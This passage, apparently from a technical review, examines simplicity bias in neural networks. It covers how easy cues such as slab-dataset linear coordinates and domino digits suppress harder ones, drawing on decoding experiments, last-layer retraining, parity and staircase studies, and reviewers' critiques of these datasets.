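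This happens because gradient descent adds up the updates from all the examples. When an example activates a hidden unit, it changes the unit's weight on each coordinate in proportion to the label times that coordinate. For the linear coordinate, this product is 1 for every example, so all the updates go in the same direction. For the slab coordinate, it is 0 for the negative examples, 1 for half of the positive ones and −1 for the other half. These updates cancel because the slab coordinate averages 0 in both classes and so has no linear correlation with the label.

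The cancellation is not exact, because a unit may be on for slightly more examples with x₂ = 1 than with x₂ = −1. Apart from sampling error, the gradient on the slab weight has the size

(1/(4√k)) · |Φ((w₁ⱼ + w₂ⱼ)/s) − Φ((w₁ⱼ − w₂ⱼ)/s)|

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the combined size of the unit's noise weights. The difference is close to zero while the slab weight w₂ⱼ is small compared with s. It shrinks further as the linear weight w₁ⱼ grows, because the linear coordinate then determines whether the unit is on, whatever the value of x₂. Meanwhile, each training step adds about ηvⱼ/2 to the linear weight, where η is the step size. After about 4/η steps, the linear weight has reached 2vⱼ, which is the 2/√k in the theorem.

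The proof makes several assumptions:

- The network has one hidden layer, and its output weights are fixed.
- The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), instead of cross-entropy.
- The initial weights are random and very small.
- The number of training steps is constant, meaning that it does not grow with d. Each step uses new examples, so training makes a single pass through the data.
- The number of examples is at least of order d², and d is large compared with √k log k.

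Under the hinge loss, an example contributes to the gradient with full weight until y·f(x) reaches 1, even if the network already classifies it correctly, and contributes nothing after that. In the proof, no example reaches 1 before the last step. The slab coordinate therefore receives little gradient because the examples' contributions cancel, while every example still has full weight.

The theorem differs from the experiments in two further ways. Its network has no bias terms (adjustable constants added to each unit's input), so it cannot directly recognize negative examples by their slab coordinate, which is always 0. With a step size of 1, the constants in the proof also require the number of coordinates, d, to exceed e^12,000, whereas the experiments usually had 50. The theorem therefore describes the limit of very large d, and only the experiments show that the same thing happens at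 ordinary sizes.

The cancellation can explain why networks prefer a linear coordinate to a slab, but not why they prefer a 5-slab to a 7-slab in MS-(5,7). The bands of both slabs are symmetric around zero, so neither kind of coordinate has any linear correlation with the label, and some other difference must explain the preference.

### Color, shape and texture

Hermann and Lampinen trained two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on 4,900 Trifeature images in which either shape and color or shape and texture always went together, so each cue in the pair predicted the label perfectly. They did not decide in advance which cue was harder. After training, they measured how well a linear decoder could read each cue from the network.

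One cue was always much more decodable than the other. When color was paired with shape, AlexNet represented color almost perfectly and shape considerably less well. When shape was paired with texture, shape was more decodable. The order was the same in ResNet-50. Hermann and Lampinen did not pair color with texture, so the full ordering (color, then shape, then texture) combines two separate comparisons.

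This order matches how well they could decode each feature from the same networks before training, which suggests that a network builds on whatever its random weights already make available. Two comparisons are weak evidence, since both would match the untrained order by chance one time in four. The equal-cue test by Scimeca and colleagues, which measured the networks' answers instead of their internal activations, supports the preference for color.

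Training sometimes left the losing cue less decodable than it was before training. After AlexNet learned from images in which shape and color went together, shape was harder to decode from two of its layers than in the untrained network. But such drops also occurred without competition between predictive cues. When Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to classify one cue and made the other two uninformative about the label, those two also became less decodable than in the untrained network, though they stayed above chance.

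A better comparison is with the same network trained on images where only shape, not color or texture, predicted the label. AlexNet then learned shape well enough that it was highly decodable from every layer examined. When color also predicted the label, the network represented shape much less clearly, even though shape was just as predictive as before.

Hermann and Lampinen also made one cue perfectly predictive and had a second cue match it in 10% to 90% of the images. Training made the perfect cue more decodable or left it at its maximum. It usually left the second cue about as decodable as before or made it less so, and the drop was similar at most levels of correlation. The second cue became slightly more decodable only when it matched the first in 90% of the images. Training may therefore make a cue that is usually right hardly any more decodable when a perfect one is available. This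 is not necessarily a mistake, because the second cue could not have improved the network's accuracy.

### When the hard cue is more reliable

In noisy LMS-7, a network that ignores the hard cues can reach at most 95% accuracy instead of 100%. Shah and colleagues trained fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers of 100, 200 or 300 units on 40,000 examples. For each of the six designs, they tried 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, and kept the combination that did best on separate validation data.

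The best networks classified between 94.0% and 94.9% of the test examples correctly. Their accuracy fell to about 50% when Shah and colleagues randomized the linear coordinate, so the networks had not learned to use the slabs. Averaging the answers of several networks did not help on a noisier version of these data.

Shah and colleagues gave these networks ample training time, allowing up to 10 million updates, or 64,000 passes through the data at the largest batch size. A threshold on the linear coordinate misclassifies about 5% of the training examples, so using more than that coordinate could reduce training error. The trained networks classified between 98.4% and 99.9% of the training examples correctly, but they fitted most of those difficult examples by memorizing them, which didn't help on new data.

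The number of examples may still have been an obstacle. A network needs more than the linear coordinate only for the 4,000 examples in that coordinate's uninformative strip. That might be too few to learn the slabs, although the full 40,000 are enough to learn the slabs on their own. In a related dataset with 20 coordinates and wider gaps between the bands, 6,000 examples were enough for a larger network.

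Marty and colleagues model the role of sample size by treating a network as if it were compressing the training labels. Encoding the labels with a rule takes the bits needed to describe the rule plus the bits needed to correct its predictions. The number of bits for the description is fixed, but the number for corrections grows with the number of examples, so the researchers expect networks to move to more complex cues as data accumulate.

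In LMS-5, every cue predicts the label perfectly and needs no corrections, so on this account networks should use the linear coordinate however many examples there are. In noisy LMS-7, the linear coordinate is uninformative about the label in 10% of the examples, and each of those takes one bit to correct, or 4,000 bits for 40,000 examples. Networks should switch to the slabs once these corrections take more bits than the extra bits needed to describe a slab rule. That extra description length depends on the network and its training method, and Marty and colleagues estimated description lengths for colored digits, not slabs. Training the same networks on larger and larger versions of noisy LMS-7 would test the prediction.

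Hermann and Lampinen got a more gradual result with their binary vectors. They kept the predictivity of the hard XOR cue at 0.9 and varied that of the easy cue. They trained a fully connected network with hidden layers of 256, 128, 64 and 64 units on 256 examples, with five runs per setting.

When the easy cue had low predictivity, the network relied on the hard one. As the easy cue became more predictive, the network relied on it more and on the hard cue less. The network switched to relying mainly on the easy cue before the two were equally predictive. At a predictivity of 0.8, the easy cue already had more influence than the hard cue did at 0.9.

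The training set is small, but it contains enough information to identify the hard cue. The hard half of the input has 120 pairs of bits. The XOR of the right pair matches the label in about 90% of the examples, while the XOR of any other pair matches in about 50%, give or take 3 percentage points. The network also learned the hard cue from the same number of examples when the easy cue predicted the label poorly. Neither a lack of data nor a lack of capacity explains why the network preferred the less reliable cue.

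Hermann and Lampinen tracked a network through training in a setting where the easy cue had a predictivity of only 0.65. They could decode the easy cue from the untrained network with about 75% accuracy, but could not decode the hard one above chance. The network learned the easy cue first, and its reliance on that cue rose sharply. As it learned the hard cue, its reliance on the easy one declined, though not to zero. At the end of training, the network still got less than 80% of the answers right when only the hard cue was informative, although it could have reached 90% by using that cue.

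Hermann and Lampinen could reliably decode the hard cue from this network only in settings where the network was using it. More powerful decoders, with a hidden layer and 2,048 training examples, recovered little more. The researchers could still decode individual bits from the hard half with about 80% accuracy, so the network had kept some of the raw input without computing the XOR.

Hermann and colleagues later compared networks with an ideal classifier on photographs of birds. They kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's. The networks responded to changes in the background's predictivity far more than the ideal classifier did. An easy cue can thus have too much influence even when the network also uses the harder one.

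### Longer training on dominoes

Shah and colleagues stopped training on the dominoes once the loss was low, so their results don't show what more training would do. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, trained for a fixed 256 passes through the data. Their dominoes used all ten digits and all ten CIFAR-10 classes. In the training images, each class of photograph always had the same digit above it, while in the test images they paired digits and photographs at random.

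They trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on about 37,500 images. At intervals during training, they recorded its last-layer activations on test images and trained a logistic regression to predict either the digit or the photograph's class from them. Their accuracies therefore measure how well each cue can be decoded from that layer.

The logistic regression identified the digit with about 99% accuracy, but the photograph with about 45% at best, compared with 10% for guessing. The same network reached about 90% when Tsoy and Konstantinov trained it on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. The digit had reduced what the network learned about the photograph.

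However, 45% is well above chance. This is consistent with Shah and colleagues' finding that their networks' answers did not depend on the photograph, because they measured what the networks relied on. The 45% also may not come from learning about photographs. The figure rose quickly at the start of training, and Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest that features useful for recognizing digits may also be somewhat useful for photographs.

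More training made the photograph harder to decode, with accuracy falling by about 8 percentage points between the 64th and the 256th pass. Tsoy and Konstantinov had expected a decline from their theory of networks with one hidden layer and very small initial weights. They proved that the hidden units of such a network first gather around a few directions, which depend on the data and not on the number of units. For data with an XOR-like pattern, they also showed that these directions come to dominate the network completely if training continues forever. This result assumes that a network with only four hidden units converges in a particular way, which they checked in simulations.

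They had therefore started ResNet-18 with weights 32 times smaller than usual, to bring it closer to the theory. With initial weights of the usual size, the decline was smaller, about 6 points, and varied more between runs.

The logistic regression normally included regularization, a mild penalty on large weights. Without it, accuracy on the photographs did not fall, but the regression needed weights about 50 times as large. The last layer therefore still contained information about the photographs, but it was much weaker than the information about the digit.

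Tsoy and Konstantinov also changed the training data so that the digit had a 5% chance of not matching the photograph. The network still relied more on the digit, but the late decline disappeared. This may be because the digit no longer predicted every training label, so using the photograph could still reduce the training error after the network had learned the digits.

Changing the training method can also increase the amount of information a network contains about the photograph. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained successive rounds of networks with projected gradient descent, a method that restricts the directions in which the weights can move. The middle layers of networks from later rounds contained substantially more information about the CIFAR-10 photographs than those of networks from early rounds.

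### Ignoring a cue and using it less

A network ignores a cue if its logits stay the same when that cue changes. If the logits change, but rarely by enough to alter the answer, the network still uses the cue, though less.

The slab experiments come closest to showing that networks ignore a cue, because the logits stayed the same when Shah and colleagues randomized all the hard coordinates. But they compared whole distributions of logits, so they could have missed a very small effect. Even in their theorem, the slab coordinate has a nonzero weight, though it remains as small as a typical weight on noise.

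With the binary vectors, the network gradually relied less on the hard cue as the easy cue became more predictive, and in the intermediate settings both cues affected its answers. The decoding results for Trifeature and the ten-class dominoes cannot establish whether a network ignores the harder cue, because they do not show how a cue affects the output.

Explanations of suppression imply different weights for the hard cue. If the easy cue only slows the learning of the hard one, as in the analysis that introduced gradient starvation, the network should still give the hard cue some weight. If the gradient contributions to the hard cue's weights cancel, as in the theorem of Shah and colleagues, those weights may hardly grow.

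The harder cue also affects how confident a network is when the cues conflict. The earlier model, whose logit changes by 3 for the digit and by 1 for the vehicle, is 98% confident when the two agree and 88% confident when they conflict. If the vehicle had no effect on the logit, the model would be 95% confident in both cases, so its confidence would not indicate the conflict.

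## Is the harder cue never learned, or learned and left unused?

Shah and colleagues measured what their networks relied on, so their domino results don't show whether a network that ignores the photograph still contains information about it. Kirichenko and colleagues looked for that information inside the network. They trained ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, from random weights on their three sets of dominoes. The lower half of each domino defines the label and shows digits, clothing or vehicles, depending on the set.

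When the digit in the upper half matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0% on all three sets, which agrees with Shah and colleagues' results. When it matched in 99% or 95% of them, the networks did better on images whose halves conflicted, and better still when the upper half was black.

Kirichenko and colleagues then trained a decoder to classify the lower half from the activations of the final convolutional layer. When the upper half predicted the label in 99% or 95% of training images, the decoder's worst-group accuracy on all three datasets was close to that of a network trained and tested on images with a black upper half. Even when the upper half predicted the label in every training image, the decoder reached about 99% for the digits 7 and 9 and also did well on coats and dresses, although the network misclassified every image in the worst group. The decoder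 did much worse on cars and trucks. Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that networks often learn the hard cue but give it too little weight.

### Last-layer retraining

The last layer of a classifier is itself linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to produce the logit, so a linear decoder trained on the same activations can take its place. Kirichenko and colleagues turned this into a repair method, which they call deep feature reweighting and others call last-layer retraining:

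1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on data in which the cues are correlated.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze all the others.
3. Take a smaller set of examples in which every combination of cue values is equally common.
4. Run these examples through the frozen layers, and fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the activations. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes many of them to zero.
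5. Use the fitted weights as the new last layer.

Replacing the last layer leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so if the repaired network can classify the lower half, the information it uses was already in the activations. In the earlier example, the model's logit changes by 3 for the digit and by 1 for the vehicle, so the model follows the digit whenever the two conflict. With a new last layer that gives the digit zero weight, the model would classify every image correctly.

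The method depends on the balanced examples in step 3. If the digit still matched the label in 95% of them, using the digit would still lower the loss, and the new layer would give it weight again. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this on two image and two text collections in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Retraining did not improve on the original network when the new examples had the same imbalance as the training data, but it helped greatly when they were better balanced. They had first suspected that retraining helps because the activations of training examples shrink toward their class average while those of unseen examples do not, but their measurements did not support this.

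Kirichenko and colleagues also retrained the last layer of a small convolutional network on the five-class colored digits. The table gives worst-group accuracy over all combinations of digit class and color.

| Training images in the color of their class | Original network | After last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
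| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

The same network reaches 94.5% when color carries no information about the class. Retraining recovers nearly all of that accuracy when color's correlation with the class is 95% or lower. At 99.5% and above, the original network is useless on its worst group, and retraining brings it to around 80%, still 14 to 17 percentage points below 94.5%.

### A control trained only on the digits

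Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on the upper halves alone, which serve as the control for these results. A decoder could read some of the lower halves even from these networks, perhaps because filters that detect the strokes of a 0 or a 1 also respond to the strokes of a 7 or the outline of a sleeve.

| Lower half | Decoded accuracy, network trained on upper halves only | Network trained on complete dominoes, 100% correlation | Network trained on complete dominoes, 95% or 99% correlation |
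|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or 9 | 92.5% | About 99% | Higher than the control |
| Coat or dress | 92.1% | About the same as the control | Higher than the control |
| Car or truck | 61.4% | About the same as the control | Higher than the control |

At 95% and 99%, the networks had learned something about the lower half on every set. At 100%, there was clear evidence of this only for the digits 7 and 9, where the error rate fell from 7.5% to about 1%.

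Kirichenko and colleagues report that the hard cue can be decoded well if the correlation is below 100%, or if the two cues differ less in difficulty than digits and vehicles do. This is correct about decoding, but good decoding under the second condition doesn't show that the network learned the hard cue. Coats and dresses meet that condition, and the control does just as well on them.

The control is also imperfect because its networks trained without any lower half, so they never had to learn to ignore one. A closer comparison would use dominoes whose lower halves are present but unrelated to the label. Hermann and Lampinen found that training can make such uninformative cues less decodable than they were in the untrained network, so the new control might score lower than the existing one, which would make the results for complete dominoes look better by comparison.

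The colored digits have no such control. A linear classifier can identify most handwritten digits from the raw pixels, so it might still be possible to decode the digits fairly accurately from a network that had learned only about color. The 77.3% at a correlation of 100% is therefore weak evidence that the network learned the digits. The results at 80% to 95% are more convincing because the original network already classified many of the conflicting images correctly at those correlations.

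### Cues that are only partly learned

Other experiments on cars and trucks found a larger loss than "almost as well" suggests. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) repeats the decoding test at a correlation of 95% and compares training with stochastic gradient descent to training with Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight.

| Worst-group accuracy on cars and trucks | Stochastic gradient descent | Adam |
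|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Upper half black | 1.7% | 20.6% |
| Decoded | 71.0% | 84.7% |

With stochastic gradient descent, the network behaves as if it had learned nothing about vehicles, even when the digit is missing, yet a new last layer gets at least 71% right in every group. The test with a black upper half was probably misleading here because, as Kirichenko and colleagues explained, a network may treat a black area as one of the digits. But 71% is only about 10 points above the accuracy of their control, which was trained without vehicles. The comparison is rough because the networks and training settings differ between the two papers, but it suggests that this network had learned rather little about vehicles.

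In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, Du (2023) paired photographs from four classes (automobile, truck, cat and dog) with two digits. In training, one digit always appeared with automobiles and cats, and the other with trucks and dogs. The digit therefore narrows the answer to two classes, and the network needs the photograph to choose between them. It can do this by distinguishing vehicles from animals, without learning to distinguish cats from dogs in the photographs.

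Du's network learned to do that. In test images that combined digits and photographs freely, it almost always chose one of the two classes that had appeared with the digit in training. When a dog appeared with the digit that had accompanied cats, the network called it a cat 99% of the time. It got the exact class right in only 49.2% of the test images, but it distinguished vehicles from animals in 96.8%, nearly as often as a network trained on the photographs alone (98.3%).

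Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on the exact class from 49.2% to 68.1%, about halfway to the 87.8% reached by the network trained on photographs alone. Some of the recovered information may be a by-product of learning to tell vehicles from animals, which Du did not control for. The network learned the part of the hard cue that could still reduce its training error, and much less of the part that the digit made unnecessary.

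### Parity and staircase data

Decoding a finished network shows what it has learned by the end, but not whether the easy cue slowed its learning. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) built a dataset for studying the course of training. Each input is a list of numbers, each 1 or −1. The core feature is a function of some of these numbers and always equals the label. The spurious feature is a function of a separate, usually smaller group of them, and the rest are noise.

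A parameter λ sets the correlation between the two functions. With probability λ, an example comes from the inputs on which they agree, and otherwise from those on which they disagree. The spurious feature therefore matches the label with probability λ, so it is uninformative at λ = 0.5 and always correct at λ = 1.

Qiu and colleagues used two kinds of function. A **parity** function of degree d is the product of d coordinates. Changing any one of them reverses the answer, so a network that uses all but one of them can do no better than guess. A **staircase** function adds up a series of products,

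x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂…x_d

and returns 1 if the total is zero or more and −1 otherwise. For the input (1, −1, 1), the sum is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the function returns −1. The first coordinate alone already gives some information about the answer, and each further term becomes easier to find once the network has learned the one before it. The training time needed grows exponentially with the degree for parities but only polynomially for staircases. The degree thus controls difficulty in a way that relates directly to how long a network takes to learn.

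Their standard network has one hidden layer of 100 units and receives new examples throughout training, so it cannot memorize a fixed set. They measured how closely its answers correlated with the core feature on balanced data, where 0 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect accuracy. They counted the core feature as learned once the correlation reached 0.95, or 97.5% accuracy.

### Delay and the correlation threshold

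The spurious feature delayed learning of the core feature in both kinds of data. Simpler spurious features generally caused longer delays, but even one nearly as complex as the core feature slowed learning. The correlation had little effect until λ reached about 0.8, after which training time rose sharply. The network still learned the core feature perfectly in the end, even at λ = 0.99.

With parities, the network learned the spurious feature completely before it began to learn the core one. It learned both at the same time with staircases, so networks do not always finish learning the easy cue before starting on the hard one.

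Qiu and colleagues explain the delay by calculating how much gradient remains once the network has learned the spurious feature. The best prediction from that feature alone is a logit of size log(λ/(1 − λ)), which makes the network λ confident in the class that the feature indicates. On the share λ of examples where the features agree, the correct class then has probability λ, so each example pulls with strength 1 − λ. On the remaining share, 1 − λ, the correct class has probability 1 − λ and the pull is λ. The average pull toward the core feature is

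λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ = 2λ(1 − λ)

Without a spurious correlation, every example would have weight ½ in the gradient at this stage. The spurious feature therefore multiplies the gradient for the core feature by 4λ(1 − λ).

| λ | Logit from the spurious feature | Gradient left for the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 36% |
| 0.95 | 2.9 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 4% |
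| 1 | Grows without limit | Approaches 0% |

This fits much of what they observed. The gradient falls slowly at first and then steeply, although the formula has no sharp threshold. The formula depends only on the correlation, and the complexity of the spurious feature determines how early in training the reduction begins. The last row also shows how perfect correlation differs from the rest. At 0.99 a small but steady gradient remains, whereas at 1 the gradient keeps shrinking as long as the network grows more confident.

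The calculation assumes that one part of the network has already learned the spurious feature as well as possible, while the rest contributes almost nothing to the output. This assumption fits the parity runs better than the staircase runs, where the network learns the two features at overlapping times. Qiu and colleagues suggest two further reasons for the threshold. One is that, at the start of training, the gradient for the spurious feature exceeds that for the core feature only above a certain correlation. The other is that a high λ makes it harder for gradient descent to redirect units that have already learned the spurious feature.

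When data are limited, a network that would otherwise learn the harder cue late may never learn it. Many of the parity runs on a fixed set of 20,000 examples ended with a low correlation with the core feature, and the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights.

Qiu and colleagues found a similar loss in dominoes with two hard halves, with cars and trucks as the spurious feature and cats and dogs as the core feature. A network trained without a correlation between the two classified about 85% of the cats and dogs correctly. A network trained with a 95% correlation classified about 69% correctly, and retraining its last layer raised this to about 78%. This second network had therefore learned more about cats and dogs than it used, but less than it would have learned without the correlation.

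### Separate groups of units

In the parity and staircase experiments, most hidden units specialized. Some kept their largest weights on the spurious coordinates throughout training. Others, which had not responded to the spurious feature early on, gradually developed large weights on the core coordinates.

Qiu and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a unit can become stuck in the first group. If each of its weights on the spurious coordinates is larger than all its weights on the core coordinates combined, the spurious coordinates determine whether the unit is on, and the gradient on its core weights averages to zero. Shah and colleagues' theorem involves a similar effect, in which the linear coordinate comes to control each unit. With some units taken up this way, a very small network might have too few left to learn the core feature.

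In image networks, no weight is tied to just one half of the picture, so Qiu and colleagues trained two new last layers, one to predict the core feature and one to predict the spurious feature. For dominoes, the core-feature layer gave large weights to 86 units and the spurious-feature layer to 81, with 5 units in common. Setting the weights of those 5 to zero barely changed the accuracy of either layer. The two cues can therefore be read from largely different units, but some units may still respond to both, because a layer can leave out a unit that carries the information it needs if another unit carries it too.

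This separation between core and spurious units helps explain why last-layer retraining works. In the parity network, the average last-layer weight was 1.53 for core units and 0.97 for spurious units. After retraining on balanced data, the averages were 0.57 and 0.01, so the spurious units were almost disconnected.

### Why the spurious feature persists

The core feature is always right, so a network that has learned it could drop the spurious feature. This is roughly what happened at a λ of around 0.6, where the spurious feature became harder to decode and its units lost weight. At high values of λ, the spurious feature remained decodable and its units kept their weights, even with a penalty on large weights.

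To explain this, Qiu and colleagues considered a network whose logit is the sum of two parts, one of size a from the core feature and one of size b from the spurious feature. Its average loss is

−λ log σ(a + b) − (1 − λ) log σ(a − b)

where σ is the sigmoid function. As long as a is finite, the network is not fully certain, and a positive b makes it more confident on the majority of examples, where the features agree. That gain outweighs the cost on the minority.

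The value of *b* that minimizes the loss is log(λ/(1 − λ)) when the core feature contributes nothing, and it declines as *a* grows. Qiu and colleagues state that it tends to zero, but their formula gives a limit of half the starting value. For λ = 0.9, *b* falls from about 2.2 to 1.1. For λ = 0.6, it falls from 0.4 to 0.2, which is small enough to fit the fading they observed. On balanced data, λ is 0.5 and the best value of *b* is zero, so retraining the last layer on such data removes the spurious feature from the decision.

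By the end of training, a network may have learned the core feature very well and still use the spurious one. Its answers will be right as long as a is larger than b, but it will be less confident when the cues conflict.

### A cue's share of the activations

Another way to judge what a network has learned is to measure how much of the variation in its activations each cue accounts for. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) showed in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* that this can be misleading. They trained a fully connected network on lists of 32 binary numbers, with one output for the easy cue, the value of one input, and another for the hard cue, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The cues were independent and each had its own label, so the network had to compute both.

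*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to report both an easy cue and a hard one, and did so perfectly on new data. The easy cue's value explained over 50% of the variance in the activations of the last hidden layer, while the hard cue's value explained only around 5%. The easy cue's share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard cue.

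A plot of the two main directions of variation in these activations would show two clusters, one for each value of the easy cue, and no trace of the hard cue. If the network keeps only those two directions, it still identifies the easy cue perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard cue falls to chance. It needs at least four directions to identify the hard cue better than chance.

The network still uses this small signal to answer questions about the hard cue. Lampinen and colleagues shifted the activations along the direction associated with the hard cue and could reverse all the network's answers about that cue without changing its answers about the easy one. Shifts along the easy cue's direction changed only the answers about the easy cue. The hard cue needed smaller shifts because the activations differed less between its two values.

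Lampinen and colleagues traced the gap in activity between the easy and hard cues to two main causes. Networks tend to devote more activity to whatever they learn first, and the gap narrowed when the network learned the hard cue before the easy one. Networks can also compute a nonlinear cue in several ways, which leave different patterns in the activations, so measuring only the final answer misses some of the activity devoted to the cue. When the researchers trained the hard cue first and counted all the patterns in its inputs, the gap disappeared.

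Networks sometimes represent the harder cue more strongly than the easy one. In one set of image experiments, residual networks (convolutional networks with connections that skip layers) represented shape more strongly than color, although they learned color faster. With dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, the choice of optimizer could also reverse which cue was represented more strongly.

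These results affect how to interpret the decoding experiments, because a decoder with a penalty on large weights can miss a cue that the network represents weakly but reliably. The late decline in Tsoy and Konstantinov's ten-class dominoes is an example.

In the network with two outputs, most units responded to the easy cue, and even those that carried information about the hard cue usually varied more with the easy one. So two cues can share units, rather than each having a separate group, and still both be fully available to the last layer.

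A network can learn a cue but represent it so weakly that later training makes little use of it. Lampinen and colleagues took a network that already computed the hard cue perfectly and trained new classifiers on its activations, using a label that both cues predicted equally often. When both cues were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one.

### Which of the 2020 findings hold?

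When the correlation in domino images was perfect, the networks relied on the upper digit alone. They could completely ignore a car or truck in the lower half, containing no more information about it than networks trained only on digits. But when the lower half showed a 7 or 9, they clearly contained some information about it, even at 100% correlation. The networks of Kirichenko and colleagues learned about all three kinds of lower half when just one image in a hundred broke the correlation.

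Two of the 2020 experiments, on noisy LMS-7 and the binary vectors, seem to contradict this, because the networks did not use the hard cue even though the easy one was imperfect. Shah and colleagues did not try to decode the slabs, so the networks may still have contained some information about them. Hermann and Lampinen tried to decode their hard cue and could not when the network did not use it, which is stronger evidence that the network had not learned it.

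Both experiments reused a fixed set of examples, and in noisy LMS-7, memorizing the difficult ones removed most of the remaining training signal for learning the slabs. More data might have helped, since networks in the parity experiments that failed on a fixed training set learned the core feature when the supply of examples was unlimited. Nobody has run that test on noisy LMS-7 or the binary vectors, so a shortage of data is a likely but unestablished explanation for these two results.

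More generally, Qiu and colleagues found that an easier cue slowed the learning of a harder one. This happened in the parity and staircase data at every level of difficulty they tried, and the results on their dominoes data were similar. How much of the hard cue a network has learned when training stops then depends on how often the cues disagree, how many examples there are and how long training lasts.

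## Is difficulty really what these datasets vary?

In all of these experiments, researchers compare a cue they call easy with one they call hard, and attribute the result to the difference in difficulty. This is justified only if the cues don't also differ in other ways that affect the result. Reviewers questioned this in 2020, when Shah and colleagues submitted their paper to NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference.

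### The reviewers' objections

In the most critical of the four published reviews of Shah and colleagues' paper, the reviewer objected that anyone can construct data on which a method biased toward simple rules will fail. The reviewer cited the "no free lunch" theorems, under which no learning method beats another on average over all possible tasks, so every bias must fail on some tasks. A failure on constructed data therefore matters in practice only if the data resemble real data. The reviewer found no argument that the slabs do, and thought the dominoes were more realistic but not enough on their own.

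This objection is strong against the claim that simplicity bias lowers accuracy, a claim that rests on noisy LMS-7. It is weaker against the results on LMS-5, where the networks do well on ordinary test data. The theorems do not predict which of several perfect cues a network will use, or that it will ignore 49 out of 50. Another reviewer had expected some simplicity bias but was surprised by its strength.

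The critical reviewer also asked whether MNIST is necessarily less complex than CIFAR-10. The assumption is intuitive, but Shah and colleagues had defined simplicity only for their numerical data and offered no way to measure it in images.

Several reviewers thought the claims went too far. One complained about the word "explains" because the paper used toy data, and some of the phenomena it claimed to explain, such as spurious features, had no formal definition.

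In their reply, the authors argued that their datasets are realistic and agreed to acknowledge that their results apply to specific, constructed data. The critical reviewer raised the score by one point but did not find the argument decisive. The reviewer who had objected to "explains" lowered the score by one point because the reply did not adequately address the overclaiming, but still hoped to see a corrected paper at the conference.

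In the first version of their paper, Shah and colleagues wrote that simplicity bias "is extreme" and "explains" why small changes to the input ruin a network's performance. In the final version, they wrote that the bias "can be extreme" and "could explain" these failures, and they tied their conclusions more closely to the proposed datasets. These changes address the complaint about overclaiming, but not the question about MNIST and CIFAR-10.

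### Other differences between the halves of a domino

A digit and a photograph differ in several ways besides the complexity of the rule that a network has to learn:

- **Contrast and color.** The digit consists of bright strokes on black and is the same in all three color channels. The photograph has many intermediate shades and colors.
- **Background.** The area around the digit is blank, while a vehicle may have a road, buildings or sky behind it.
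- **Variety within a class.** One handwritten 0 looks much like another. Automobiles differ in model, color and viewing angle.
- **Position.** The digit is always in the upper half and near its center. The vehicle is always in the lower half, and its place within the photograph varies.
- **Attainable accuracy.** The digit allows a network to classify every test image correctly, while GoogLeNet reached 95.4% with the photographs alone. For that network, the digit was also the slightly more reliable cue on new images.

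Not all of these differences compete with difficulty as an explanation. Variety within a class is probably one of the main reasons photographs are hard to learn. Contrast does compete, because a network might favor a high-contrast cue even if the rule for using the other cue were just as simple.

The slab data avoid most of these problems, since every coordinate is a number between −1 and 1 and the random rotation removes any effect of position. The scales are still not quite equal. The average square of a linear coordinate is about 0.37, compared with 0.20 for a 5-slab coordinate, so the linear one is about 1.4 times as large. But there are 49 slab coordinates and only one linear coordinate, so the slabs account for most of the variation in the input. Their smaller scale is unlikely to be the reason that networks ignore them.

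Blanking out half of a domino can also give misleading results, because a network may treat the black upper half, an unusual input, as a 1. The earlier model that uses both cues but gives the digit more weight would then classify every image as a truck. Its core-only accuracy would be 50%, the same as for a model that ignores vehicles completely. An accuracy near 50% therefore doesn't show whether a network uses the vehicles, but a high accuracy is much clearer evidence, because a network can only reach it by using the lower half.

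### Color as the more predictive cue

In the two-class colored digits, as *Invariant Risk Minimization* points out, color predicts the training labels better than digit shape does. A network may therefore use color without any bias toward simple rules.

This is not a flaw for the dataset's original purpose. Its designers, and later papers such as *Fishr* (2021), treat reliance on color as a failure because the relation between color and label reverses in the test images. That reason holds whether or not color is easy to learn.

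*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes a version with the roles swapped, so that color has a stable relation to the label and the digit's relation to it changes. Mathematically, both versions are the same problem with two binary cues, but the failures of invariant risk minimization, the training method under study, were easier to see when color was the stable cue. The results therefore depend on how the network processes color and digits as well as on the correlations.

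The exchanged version would also work as a test of simplicity bias with ordinary training. The digit would predict the label better than color does, so a network that still relied on color would make avoidable mistakes.

### Competing definitions of "easy"

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a unified, formal definition of a shortcut feature, and that any definition has to compare one feature with another. That comparison depends on what "easier" means, and the studies differ on this.

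Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, define difficulty as the lowest degree of polynomial that separates the classes without test errors. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, use "prediction depth", the number of layers a trained network needs to classify an image. At each layer, they find the 29 training images whose activations are nearest to the image's and take the most common class among them. The prediction depth is the earliest layer after which that class no longer changes.

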